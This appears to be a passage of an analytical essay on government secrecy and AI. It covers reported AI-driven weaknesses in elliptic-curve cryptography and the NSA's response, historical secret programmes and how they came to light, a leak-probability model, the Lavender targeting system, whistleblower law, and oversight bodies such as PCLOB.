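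His inference is good but not conclusive. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, so part of its advice may have repeated an old rule. The stronger clue is that the NSA still allowed 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems, although NIST rates it as weaker than P-256. An agency with no new concern about P-256 would have little reason to restrict it more than RSA.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew the same conclusion and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken". He warned that cryptographers use this word for any code that is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read real messages. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed but couldn't give details. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Prince advised people to assume that the problem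 affected both RSA and elliptic curves. But Bellovin thought the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggested that AI had made no progress against it. Prince may have known something that Bellovin didn't, or he may just have been cautious, and a bank that relies on RSA can't run a test to find out which.

Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, objects to this dependence on clues. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he wrote that, as he understood it, the people who knew the facts were sworn to secrecy, and that experts who spoke out risked losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. He worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too quickly and cause outages. He wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA.

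### The NSA's request to the AI companies

Outsiders know even less about what the government asked the companies to do. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The sources also described proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

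VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no pause in their joint statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Some request probably took place, since two news organisations reported it separately, but its terms and legal basis remain secret.

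VandeHei went further, writing that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government's hidden review of private AI models extends beyond the framework that Protect Democracy has sued to see. VandeHei thought the approach looked smart and proactive, but readers have only his account of it.

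### The case for restriction and the case against

The case for keeping the attack methods secret for now is strong. Organisations need time to replace vulnerable codes, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish before the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods before then could help criminals and foreign governments. Some of the damage would be permanent. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and nobody can re-encrypt a message that an adversary has already copied.

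Officials also have a reason to worry about the research itself, because doing it creates work that others could steal. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Geo News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

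Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people gain confidence in a code when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, an adversary may find a weakness they would have found, while defenders remain unaware of it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

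Her second point is the stronger one. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they separately found weaknesses in recent months. They don't say whether they found the same ones, but if two companies can find such weaknesses at about the same time, a third probably can too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Schneier expected OpenAI's restrictions on its own researchers to help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up.

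The secrecy around DES also put users of other ciphers at risk. DES was protected against differential cryptanalysis, but designers elsewhere didn't know their ciphers needed the same protection. A Japanese company published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later used differential cryptanalysis to break a standard version of it with a few thousand chosen messages. If American companies know which kinds of mathematics are weak and can't tell anyone, someone may now be designing a cipher that relies on them.

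Giving the NSA a "first look" is also a problem because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. It could use a weakness for spying while deciding when to warn the public. No public evidence shows that it did this with the 2026 findings, and it did issue a warning. But after Dual_EC, people have good reason to want someone else to decide when to warn them.

Withholding the methods until most important systems have changed codes therefore seems justified, and Goldwasser and the companies largely agree. The arguments for stopping the research and for refusing to name the affected codes are weaker. Naming the codes could show rivals where to look, but the NSA's advice already largely does so. Meanwhile, ordinary organisations have to choose between Valsorda's reading and Prince's.

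The companies could also give outsiders something to test without publishing a method. Suppose independent cryptographers made fresh keys on elliptic curves of 120, 140 and 160 bits and asked a company to recover them. With the standard published attack, each extra 20 bits makes the job about a thousand times harder. A company that recovered all three in similar times would show that it had a new method, and the timings would help outsiders estimate the danger to 256-bit curves. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually allow more precise demonstrations. If the government objected that even this test reveals too much, it would have to explain what an adversary would learn from the timings that the NSA's list hadn't already suggested.

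## Secret surveillance and nuclear programmes, and how they came to light

Outsiders could examine DES and Dual_EC because the government had published the algorithms. With a secret programme, they usually have nothing to examine, so they learn about it only when officials announce it, a document becomes public or an insider talks. The atomic bomb project was kept from the public for about three years, and the names of some patients whom its doctors had injected with plutonium were kept from the public for almost half a century.

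### The Manhattan Project

The US government spent about 2 billion dollars building the atomic bomb during the Second World War without telling voters. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) calculated from a once-secret personnel report that the workforce peaked at 125,310. Because of turnover, roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or about one American in 250. Most of them didn't know what they were making. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many found out from radio reports about Hiroshima.

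Congress paid for the atomic bomb, but few members knew it. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, explained in a memo that the money came from the army engineers' budget and a fund called "Expediting Production". When officials needed more, they mentioned the project in general terms to a House subcommittee in secret session. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that only seven or eight lawmakers knew about the project when congressional leaders passed $800 million for it. One of them apparently told a reporter, and House Speaker Sam Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism to stop the story.

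Senator Harry Truman came close to discovering the atomic bomb project on his own. In June 1943, his committee on waste and corruption in war production began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, the general in charge of the project had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility.

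The department's history also says that Truman didn't know the Manhattan Project existed until he became president in April 1945, which is a little too strong. In July 1943 he wrote to a former Senate colleague that he had heard the site was for a plant to make a secret weapon that would cause a terrific explosion. The bomb was a shallow secret for Truman, and he chose not to ask more. That may well have been the right choice in wartime, but citizens who relied on his committee to find waste couldn't know that it had agreed to skip one of the war's most expensive projects.

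The Manhattan Project leaked constantly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that security agents handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, mostly through careless talk. Several clergymen in the South alarmed the agents by preaching about the energy in uranium 235, which they had read about in a Bible college pamphlet. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed a story about a guarded city at Los Alamos under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how censors stopped Time magazine from following it up. The Cleveland story included local rumours of huge explosions and of a ray that stopped car engines, and readers couldn't tell which to believe.

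The Soviet Union learned much more about the atomic bomb than American voters did. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew from his spies. The public heard on 6 August, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, and the government published a report on the science behind the bomb six days later. Voters could therefore judge the decision to build and use the bomb only after it had been carried out. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up its own committee to oversee it.

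### The plutonium injections

The 1945 announcement left out the experiments on patients. According to the Nuclear Museum, doctors at hospitals connected with the project injected 18 people with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. They wanted to learn how to estimate the plutonium left in a worker's body from the amount in urine and faeces. Other patients received uranium, polonium or americium.

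At first the reason for secrecy was military, since plutonium itself was secret. In April 1947, however, an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission wrote that documents about experiments on humans should stay classified because they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

A few publications reported the injections in 1976, and *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a report by House subcommittee staff, described them in 1986. Neither disclosure had much effect. The public still knew the patients only by codes such as CAL-3.

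Eileen Welsome, a reporter at The Albuquerque Tribune, spent six years identifying the injected patients. She found, for example, that CAL-3 was Elmer Allen, a railway porter. Doctors had amputated his leg after it was injected. Democracy Now! says that the patients had not known about the injections. Welsome's articles appeared in November 1993 and won a Pulitzer Prize.

This time the government responded. Goodman writes that the reporting shocked the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, who persuaded President Clinton to appoint an outside committee, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) describes the committee's 925-page report, which was based on hundreds of thousands of pages of records. The committee concluded that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to be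 honest about it. Clinton apologised, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 victims. Clinton also tightened the rules for classified research on people.

The story was probably harder to ignore in 1993 than in 1986 because it now included names and families. But the Cold War had also ended, and O'Leary wanted to open her department's files. A reporter with the same evidence ten years earlier might have got only a brief denial.

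### Total Information Awareness

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness (TIA) in 2002 to search government databases and people's personal records for signs of terrorist plots. TIA resembled today's AI systems more closely than the other cases here, and it started in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put the 2003 budget for the research programmes behind it at $137.5 million. After an outcry over privacy, Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden requiring a detailed report. In September 2003 Congress ended TIA's funding and closed the office that ran it.

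The same law exempted certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence from the ban. The text in the Congressional Record leaves the description of these tools to a classified annex. Secrecy News (2003) pointed out the exception immediately. IEEE Spectrum reported that eight of the office's programmes could also continue elsewhere in DARPA, and quoted David Sobel, a privacy lawyer, who said that closing the office drove data mining "underground".

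Anyone who read the law could therefore see that something would continue, but not what it was or where it would happen. In February 2006 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, whether TIA was still active. According to SourceWatch's *Topsail*, Negroponte said he didn't know, and Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, would answer a related question only in closed session.

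Three weeks later, Shane Harris reported in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) that TIA research had moved to a group that built technology mainly for the NSA. He drew on documents and unnamed intelligence sources. Officials had renamed the main projects, often keeping the same contracts, so a citizen who searched for TIA after 2003 would have found only the announcement of its end. TeachPrivacy lists "Basketball" and "Topsail" among the new names.

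Harris's article showed that research had continued, but not that the NSA was using the tools on Americans. The 2003 law limited the tools to operations abroad or against people who weren't US citizens. Outsiders couldn't check whether the NSA obeyed this limit, and the article led to no visible change in the law.

### Americans' phone records

In October 2001 the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. At first it acted on the president's orders. In 2006 the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to approve the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

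Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain records "relevant to an authorized investigation". An ordinary reader would take this to mean the records of a suspect and perhaps the people around her. The government argued in secret that everyone's phone records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered. So citizens who read the law couldn't know how the government interpreted it.

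Judges, phone company staff and the congressional intelligence committees knew about the NSA's collection of phone records. Other members of Congress could read a classified briefing paper before voting to renew the law the NSA relied on, although in 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't pass the paper on to them. USA Today had reported in 2006 that the NSA had a huge database of call records, but the government wouldn't confirm it.

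Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act but couldn't reveal it. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans found out how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". His warning made the interpretation a shallow secret, meaning that people knew it existed but not what it said. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) then sued for documents about it and lost in 2012.

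At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden, who had sent him the question the day before, knew the answer was false but couldn't say so without disclosing classified information. Clapper, who was never prosecuted, later called his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

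Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the proof. On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order he had leaked. According to ZwillGen, the order required the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records every day. The government confirmed the programme within about a day.

The leaked order also let people challenge the programme in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a case against another surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government had probably intercepted their calls. After the leak, the ACLU could show that its phone company had received an order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal appeals court in New York accepted the ACLU's right to sue.

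In May 2015 the three judges ruled unanimously that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. According to The Intercept (2015), they called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted". In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. Because Section 215 was about to expire, the judges did not order the programme to stop immediately. An oversight board had already found in 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis.

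In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed approval from a secret court to search them. The law also required the government to publish that court's important rulings, at least in summary. The NSA stopped using the replacement system in 2019.

| Programme | Time hidden | What the public heard meanwhile | Who revealed it | What changed |
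|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 years | Rumours, which censors discouraged | The president | Civilian control and a committee in Congress |
| Plutonium injections | 31 years, and 48 for the names | Nothing, then reports without names | A newspaper reporter | Inquiry, apology and compensation |
| TIA research after 2003 | Over 2 years | Congress had ended TIA, with a classified exception | A magazine reporter, with documents and sources | Nothing visible |
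| Phone records | Almost 12 years | A press report, a senator's hints and a false denial | A contractor | A court ruling and a new statute |

### How likely somebody is to talk

The table, like any list of exposed secrets, leaves out the ones that are still hidden. People often assume that a big secret would have come out by now because someone would have talked. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to put numbers on that assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance *L* that a secret comes out within *t* years as:

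$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody reveals it that year is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *N*. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does, and the rest of the formula adds up the risk over *t* years. Grimes published a correction five weeks later that changed the method for groups that grow or shrink, but not this version, in which *N* stays the same.

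Grimes used a *p* of about 4 in a million. If 1,000 people know a secret for 25 years, the formula gives about a 10% chance of exposure. For 30,000 people over six years, it gives about 49%.

The second figure matches the NSA case because Grimes calculated *p* from that case. The NSA had roughly 30,000 staff, and Snowden exposed PRISM, its programme for collecting internet communications, after about six years. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by then, so the formula returns the number he put in, apart from rounding, rather than predicting it.

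He estimated *p* from three scandals and used the lowest result, which came from PRISM. The others were the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI, which gave a value 60 times higher than PRISM's. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets came out, so they can't show how often secrets stay hidden. He also points out that the cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals.

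Grimes admits that using exposed cases might make *p* too high, but thinks his other choices more than offset this. He counted everyone at the NSA as if they all knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, *p* would be about 30 times higher. These two choices bias *p* in opposite directions, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

The number of people counted matters just as much when applying the formula to a new case. The formula gives a 70% chance of exposure over three years for the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but about 2% if only 2,000 people understood what the project was for. The project's 1,500 leak cases, and the plutonium injection reports that the public ignored, also contradict Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret.

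Grimes also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. His 2021 follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, makes this assumption explicit. In a real agency, the same oath, bosses and fear of prison influence everyone. If there are many secret programmes, each known to 30,000 people, Grimes's *p* implies that about 94% of them come out within 25 years. If strict discipline means that nobody ever talks in half the programmes, while people in the other half are twice as likely to talk, the average *p* is the same, but only about 50% come out in that time.

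The formula also has a smaller fault. It treats the yearly chance of a leak as the average number of leaks per year, so the calculated chance of exposure in the first year can never exceed 63%, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. This barely affects the results for small groups.

Grimes's model is still useful against claims that need hundreds of thousands of people to lie for decades, such as a faked moon landing, but it is almost no help with secrets that few people know. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that if 100 people know something, Grimes's numbers give only a 4% chance of exposure in a century. A citizen who has heard no leak about a classified AI system can therefore infer almost nothing about whether it exists if only 100 people would know of it.

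### Whether AI makes secrets easier to keep

If software does work that once needed hundreds of analysts, fewer people have to know about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that leaders have always depended on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and that AI could replace many of them. Their argument about seizures of power also applies to secret programmes, since people who can refuse an order can also report it. In Grimes's model, cutting the number who know from 1,000 to 50 reduces the chance of exposure over 25 years from about 10% to 0.5%. His value for *p* may be far off, but exposure is still less likely when fewer people know.

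Few government agencies build their own large AI models, so staff at AI companies and cloud providers may know that a programme exists even if they can't see what it does. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, for example, put details about classified networks on the public record. A government that can build and run its models entirely in-house will find it easiest to keep its programmes secret.

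### Lavender

The best-known leak about a military AI system came from Israel. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. According to Common Dreams, all six had served in the war and worked directly with AI that helped choose targets.

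+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that in the first weeks of the war officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. Democracy Now! reported that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men who had been marked so that the army could strike when they were at home with their families.

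The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If this held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. That figure doesn't include relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the system had identified correctly.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, and called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army's position was that the software only advised and humans made the key decisions. The army therefore accepted that Lavender existed but disputed reports of what it did and how carefully people checked it.

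A week later The Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk that makes the denial hard to accept in full. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine learning tool that found new suspected militants by their similarity to known ones. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said people made the final decisions, which fits the army's account. The video is strong evidence that the army had such a tool, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked the results in 2023.

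Six officers with direct experience are a good source, particularly because they described conduct that reflected badly on themselves. But they all spoke to the same journalist, and readers can't see which claims came from one officer and which from all six. The Guardian's story, published at the same time, was not separate confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). No outside tester appears to have examined Lavender, so the error rate comes from what the officers remembered of an internal check.

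A later leak had a clearer effect. In August 2025 the same three publications reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft could act because the data was on its servers. No company has announced a similar step over Lavender.

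### What the law protects

In the United States, an insider who thinks a classified AI system breaks the law has some protection if she reports it to the right official, but none if she gives classified details to a journalist.

Most federal employees can tell anyone, including the press, about lawbreaking or serious danger, as long as the information isn't classified or secret under another law. The law that allows this excludes the intelligence agencies. A 1998 law instead lets intelligence staff take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees.

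The law bans agencies from punishing people who follow this route. Since 2018 the ban has also covered intelligence contractors, so Snowden had weaker protection in 2013 than a contractor would have now. But intelligence staff generally can't enforce the ban in court and have to rely on inspectors general and other officials to review their complaints.

The route can fail at several points. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress until its existence was public. Inspectors general also have less protection from removal in practice than they have by law. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the one at the Defense Department. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

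Thomas Drake, an NSA official, first used official channels, complaining to Congress and the Defense Department's inspector general that a surveillance project was wasteful. He later spoke to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the 1917 Espionage Act, but their case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a minor offence. Snowden said that Drake's treatment had influenced his own decision to go to the press in 2013.

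People charged under the US Espionage Act can't defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent journalists one classified report on Russian hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. Snowden faces charges under the same law and lives in Russia. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public interest defence either, and the country's main whistleblowing law doesn't cover staff of the intelligence agencies.

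### The case against leaks

In his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*, Rahul Sagar doubts that courts and legislatures can check secrecy on their own, so he accepts that unauthorised disclosures may be the most effective check available. He still finds them troubling because voters choose a president and a Congress to decide what stays secret, and nobody elected the leaker or the newspaper editor who overrules them. A leaker may also see only part of a programme and misunderstand it. If she stays anonymous, the public can't tell whether she wants to expose a crime, win an argument inside the agency or damage a rival.

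Sagar would therefore excuse a leak only if it reveals a real abuse of power, rests on clear evidence, does no disproportionate harm to national security and discloses no more than necessary. The leaker must also give her name, so that others can judge her motives.

Snowden met some of these conditions. He identified himself, and the Verizon order was conclusive evidence of a programme that judges later found unlawful. But he also copied a vast number of other files, many about spying on foreign governments, and left it to journalists to choose what to publish. US officials say this did great damage. Most of their evidence is classified, so the public can't weigh the damage against the benefit.

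The Lavender officers fail Sagar's test on identity because they spoke anonymously. Requiring them to give their names seems too demanding where the law would punish them for speaking at all. A journalist can partly make up for missing names by checking that sources held the jobs they describe, though readers then have to trust the journalist.

Sagar's objection about elected authority is weaker when officials have misled elected representatives. Few voters had meaningfully approved the government's reading of Section 215, because Congress renewed the law while many of its members didn't know what it allowed. The objection is much stronger against someone who leaks the technical details of a lawful system, such as the signs a counterterrorism model detects.

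## Reports by overseers with access to secrets

A leak usually depends on somebody willing to break the law. But governments also allow some courts, committees, inspectors and boards to examine secret programmes on the public's behalf and tell others what they found. These cleared overseers differ in what they see and whom they report to, and their powers vary widely.

| Overseer | What it can see | Whom it tells | What it can stop |
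|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees of the US Congress | Classified briefings, documents and budgets | Other members, and occasionally the public | Any programme, if Congress bans it or cuts its money |
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | The agency's head and Congress, and sometimes the public | Nothing, because they only recommend |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Mainly what the government puts in an application | The government, and since 2015 the public in important cases | Surveillance that needs its approval |
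| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | The president, Congress and the public | Nothing, because it only recommends |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agencies' files, systems and staff | The prime minister, and the public through an annual report | Warrants that need a judge's approval |

The committees have the strongest powers, but their members can rarely tell voters why they did or didn't use them. The Senate's rules allow it to publish classified material over the president's objection, but it has apparently never done so. Congress may also be too inattentive. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described it as "missing in action" on the testing of advanced AI models.

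Inspectors general can't stop anything, but they can find mistakes that a court misses. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four, but the inspector general compared them with the FBI's files and found 17 significant errors and omissions. He then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported facts. The Justice Department later told the court that only two of the mistakes in the sample were material, so most were probably minor. But the judges couldn't have found even the serious mistakes by reading more carefully, because they had seen only the applications.

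### One programme, two verdicts

Two overseers with access to classified information reached opposite conclusions about whether the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records was legal. The surveillance court first approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act in May 2006 and renewed its approval about every 90 days, or roughly 30 times by January 2014. That month, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

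PCLOB is an independent agency with five seats, and no more than three members can belong to the same party. All the seats were empty from January 2008 to August 2012, and the chairman took office only a week before Edward Snowden's leak exposed the programme. Thirteen senators then asked the board to investigate.

According to PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the board's members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, read secret court opinions and inspectors general's reports, and watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA. They also heard from former judges, technologists and privacy campaigners at two public meetings. Intelligence officials checked draft passages for factual mistakes, and the government reviewed the text for classified details. The board wrote that this review had not affected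 its analysis.

The members learned that the NSA kept the phone records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 100 contacts, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

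PCLOB gave four reasons why Section 215 didn't allow this. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. If everyone's calls were "relevant", the word no longer limited anything. The companies had to hand over new records each day, but the law covered only records they already had. The law let the FBI obtain records for its investigations and didn't mention the NSA. The board also found that the programme broke a separate law on the privacy of phone customers' records.

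Any lawyer could have made most of these arguments after the leak, but finding out whether the programme worked required access to the case files. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

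Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the finding that the programme was illegal and with the recommendation to end it. Brand considered the government's reading of the law reasonable, and Cook thought her colleagues had measured the programme's usefulness too narrowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014) records the public hearing held three weeks later.

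### Why the court and the board disagreed

PCLOB's account suggests that it is unfair to call the surveillance court a rubber stamp, as people often do, for approving nearly every application. The court's legal staff look for flaws in a draft application, and the government can change or withdraw it after learning what the judge thinks. Between July and September 2013, 24.4% of the matters before the court changed substantively during this process. Ordinary courts approve an even higher share of wiretap applications in criminal cases.

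A more serious problem was that the judges heard arguments only from the government. The court's staff pointed out weaknesses, but it was not their job to argue the other side. Hearing one side works tolerably well for a request to watch one suspect, which resembles an ordinary search warrant. To approve the phone records programme, a judge had to decide whether a law about relevant records could cover the whole country's phone records, and nobody at the hearing argued that it couldn't. Former judges of the court told the board that hearing opposing views would have greatly improved decisions like this one.

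The judges also relied on the government for facts. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new phone records each day against a list of 17,835 numbers, although officials had found the required suspicion for only 1,935 of them. The violation had begun with the programme, more than two and a half years earlier, but the court hadn't discovered it. Judge Reggie Walton reprimanded the agency and restricted its searches for several months.

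The two bodies also had different jobs. Section 215 required the court to decide whether records were relevant to an investigation, not whether collecting them had ever stopped an attack. Walton demanded evidence of the programme's value in 2009, but he had to get it from officials who wanted it to continue. PCLOB's statute required it to weigh the need for a counterterrorism measure against the harm to privacy, so it had to find out how useful the measure was.

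Finally, the board could publish. Until August 2013, seven years after first approving the collection and almost three months after the leak, the court issued no opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed it. Someone who writes for critical readers has more reason to look for holes in an argument. But secrecy can't fully explain the court's decisions, because its judges kept renewing the programme after it became public. The legal question was harder than the board's majority made it sound. A trial judge in New York who heard both sides in open court also upheld the programme in December 2013, though the appeals court later overruled him.

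PCLOB recommended that the surveillance court hear from independent lawyers in important cases. Congress partly adopted the idea in 2015 by requiring the court to appoint outside advisers on significant new questions unless a judge decides that doing so isn't appropriate.

The board's success is weaker evidence about oversight of deep secrets. Before the leak, its members had chosen a different surveillance law as a priority. Even if they had investigated the phone records, the government could have classified their findings, and the public might have learned nothing.

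### The board since January 2025

On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc, one of those removed, explained to Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs three members to conduct business.

LeBlanc and another removed member, Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton, who had reprimanded the NSA in 2009, heard their case. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, May 2025), he called PCLOB "an independent, nonpartisan board of experts" and ruled the removals unlawful. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. It thought the government would probably win, because the board's statute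 doesn't clearly limit the president's power to remove members. Senator Ron Wyden and ten other members of Congress asked the court to protect the board, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025).

The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on 29 June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from removing the commission's members without cause. They overruled a 1935 precedent. A court could still treat PCLOB differently because, unlike the commission, it doesn't enforce rules against anyone, but the ruling has made its members' case much harder.

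On 13 November, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to side with them. Four days later, Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that an appeals panel had considered removals from two "obscure government boards", apparently including PCLOB. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

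Even if the members win, PCLOB may not be able to work normally. Felten could have served only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but he and Williams would still be one short of the three members the board needs.

Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez (2025), in *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy*, wrote that the removals left the board "impotent as an oversight body". That is a little too strong, because the board's staff still publish reports. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 staff report that criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats and found that the process had little effect on where the bureau put its resources.

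Another staff report that year praised Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, and Williams wrote an op-ed urging Congress to renew it. The staff may well be right about the law, but readers can't compare their arguments with a dissent, as they could with the majority's arguments and two dissents in 2014, because the board has only one member.

### Why AI makes overseers' work harder

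An inspector checking the phone records programme could pick out one search, find the official who had approved the number, and judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. But if a model ranks a million phone numbers by risk, there may be no written explanation of a number's rank for the inspector to assess.

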